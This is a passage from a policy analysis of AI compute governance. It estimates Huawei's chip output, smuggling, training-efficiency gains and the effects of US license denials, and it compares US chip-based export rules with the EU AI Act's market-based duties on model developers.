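This problem shrinks each year as chip sales grow. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, then one year after the 2026 remote access rule, chips sold before it would account for 40% of all the AI computing power ever sold, and after two years, 16%. But the old chips would still work, so an operator with 30,000 H100s and no wish to expand could keep renting them out for training for years, with little reason to fear losing access to new chips.

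The second step fails for chips from Chinese factories. They make up a small share of the world's supply, but one large enough to matter for the reasons already given. The next part covers them in detail.

The first step is true of the strongest models at any given time, but it becomes less true of any fixed level of ability as training gets more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, the slow end of Barnett's range, a result that takes 29,000 H100s today would take 9,700 in a year and 3,200 in two. A cluster of 29,000 needs about 36 megawatts before cooling, while a cluster of 3,200 needs only about 4.

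Developers can also save computing power through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling a US model and of training its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers that it reached through Thailand. Gear Live points out that no court has tested these allegations. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* predicts that the gap in ability between US and Chinese models will be narrower than the gap in computing power, partly because of distillation.

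How much this weakens the argument depends on the purpose of the oversight. Officials can still learn who is training the strongest models by watching the largest clusters, but if they worry that any model above a certain ability is dangerous, tracking chips will help them less every year.

Some developers need no US supplier. A developer in China who trains on Huawei chips in a Chinese data center, for example, has no contact with anyone BIS can question. The same is true of someone who downloads a published model and adapts it on a few dozen chips that a previous owner bought years ago. The first group is growing, partly because the Chinese government wants it to. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators have told new data center projects that receive state funding to use only domestic AI chips.

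The United States can therefore expect, for now, to learn about most very large training runs outside China if it enforces its rules and host countries help. Its control of the chip supply gives it much less information about runs inside China or smaller runs anywhere.

### How many chips China can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and SMIC, China's most advanced chip factory, makes many of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so their combined computing power equals that of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will produce. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's ranges most favorable to Huawei, the share is only 6%.

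The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips next to the processor that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI built its estimate by working out how much memory Huawei could get from each source:

| Ascend model | Chips in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier |
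| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory, and a teardown of the 910C found processors from TSMC. The table of the world's chips counts Huawei's chips as Chinese-made, but US and allied export controls still affect how many it can produce. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026. If it then had only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

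By these percentages, China can't make enough chips to supply the world, or even itself, but it may still be able to train large models on the chips it makes. On paper, 880,000 H100e is enough for 30 simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. The real number is much lower, because half of the chips are 950PRs, which Huawei designed mainly for reading users' prompts, and because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably reach a smaller share of their rated speed. But a single run of that size needs only about 58,000 950DT chips, and Huawei should make 320,000.

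Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers are trying to train models on domestic chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chips have begun to be used for training models as well as running them. DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips, though SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that using them had already delayed the training of an earlier one. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, and to pay more when they can't.

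US law does not reach Chinese-made chips, but outsiders can estimate their total production and find some of the large sites that use them. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production also matches the 1.5 million chips that the Wall Street Journal says Huawei expects to ship. It is much harder for outsiders to be sure they have found every large site, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treats counts of Chinese clusters as lower bounds.

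### Does refusing chips cost the United States information?

Critics of strict controls argue that refusing buyers makes AI computing harder to oversee, because those whom BIS turns away go to smugglers, foreign data centers or Huawei. HeadTopics reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang also says the controls encourage Chinese competitors. Gear Live describes a similar objection, that limits on renting computing power move demand elsewhere without removing it.

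The critics' clearest example is a set of license applications that became public through the US House of Representatives on November 19, 2026. According to ChinaTalk, ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without action. They gave BIS the names of the buyers, the number of chips and the countries, which is more than it knew about most rentals in the region. Other organizations affected by US controls have looked for less visible routes. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries.

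Smuggling also grew after the United States tightened its rules. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a license for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China under the earlier limits. Between then and July, smugglers brought over $1 billion of AI chips into China, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch AI cites. Epoch AI's own estimate of smuggled computing power rose from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025.

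That evidence is weaker than it looks. The smugglers' customers most wanted the B200, which is far more powerful than the H20, so many would probably have bought smuggled chips even if H20s had stayed available. The threefold rise is also not much faster than the 2.5-fold yearly growth in world sales, and both smuggling estimates have wide ranges.

Lawful access doesn't guarantee visibility either, because China can refuse it. When the United States lifted its H20 restrictions in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, Epoch AI notes, and Beijing later held up purchases of the H200 too. Refusing the chips can't quickly raise Chinese production, because Huawei is limited by its supply of memory rather than by demand. Huang's warning is more convincing over ten years than over two, since a protected home market gives Chinese memory and chip makers money and a reason to improve.

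Supporters of denial have a more basic reply that a rival still has its computing power even if US officials can see it. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if China received three million H200s in 2026, its own factories would not be able to supply as much computing power before 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* finds that selling H200s helps Chinese firms make up for their shortage when they train leading models, at least in the short term.

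ChinaTalk has tried to estimate how many months China would be delayed by losing access to rented chips. It counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, since leading models need large ones, and estimates that rentals supply a third of the computing power that Chinese developers can use for such training. By the end of 2028, China would reach a given level of computing power a little over a month later for every ten percentage points of that rented power that the 2026 remote access rule stops. At that rate, the rule would have to stop somewhat more than half of the rentals to cause the six-month delay in the article's title. ChinaTalk calls its figures illustrative, and the result depends most on how many licenses BIS grants and how many rentals it fails to notice.

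Whether BIS should deny a license depends partly on the size of the order. A Chinese firm that wants 300 chips can find them on the black market, so BIS loses information and gains little by refusing it a license. A firm that wants 100,000 in one place has few substitutes, so refusing it does hold back its capability. If the aim is to slow China down, the evidence favors denying these large orders. If the aim is only to know who is training large models, BIS gave up a good deal of information when it sent back the applications from ByteDance and Alibaba. ChinaTalk itself has argued that the US government can't know how China uses its computing power without customer checks or something similar.

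### Duties tied to the market

A government can also attach duties to selling AI models, whatever chips the developer used. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers developers who put a general-purpose model on the EU market even if they are based elsewhere. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

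Computing power triggers both the US and EU rules, but at different points. About 2,900 H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, in 100 days at 40% of peak speed. The US threshold of 12 million TPP, or 758 H100s, is about a quarter as many chips. The US rule applies before training starts and covers everything the customer runs except recommender systems, while the EU's duties depend on what the developer has trained or is about to finish training.

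The table compares how the two approaches treat four invented developers.

| Developer | Duties tied to chips (US) | Duties tied to the market (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firm that rents 5,000 H100s in Johor for 100 days and sells its model in Europe | License needed for the chips; seller must ask about the customer | Covered |
| Chinese firm that trains on 60,000 Huawei chips at home and sells its model in Europe | None | Covered |
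| Chinese firm that trains on smuggled chips and sells only in China | Chips are there unlawfully, but officials may not know | None |
| US firm that trains in Virginia and uses the model only for its own research | No general duty to report | Probably none until the model reaches the market |

Market duties cover the second developer, whom export controls can't reach, and they won't weaken if China learns to make better chips. They also fall on the company that knows most about the model, whereas a landlord in Johor or a server maker in Taiwan can say little about what the model can do.

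Developers can avoid these rules by staying out of the market. A military laboratory can do this, as can a company that sells only at home or keeps its best model to itself. The Commission also relies on the developer's own account of how much computing the training took. A company that publishes its weights and has no office or customers in Europe has little to lose from a fine, and withdrawing the model on the Commission's order wouldn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

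Records of computing power could help with the second of these problems. A cloud provider's bill can be used to estimate the size of a training run to within about a factor of two, so it could show that a developer declared 5 × 10^24 FLOP after renting enough chips for 5 × 10^25. But the EU would have to get the bill from a provider that may be in Malaysia, using American chips under US conditions, and neither BIS nor the Malaysian government has any duty to pass it on.
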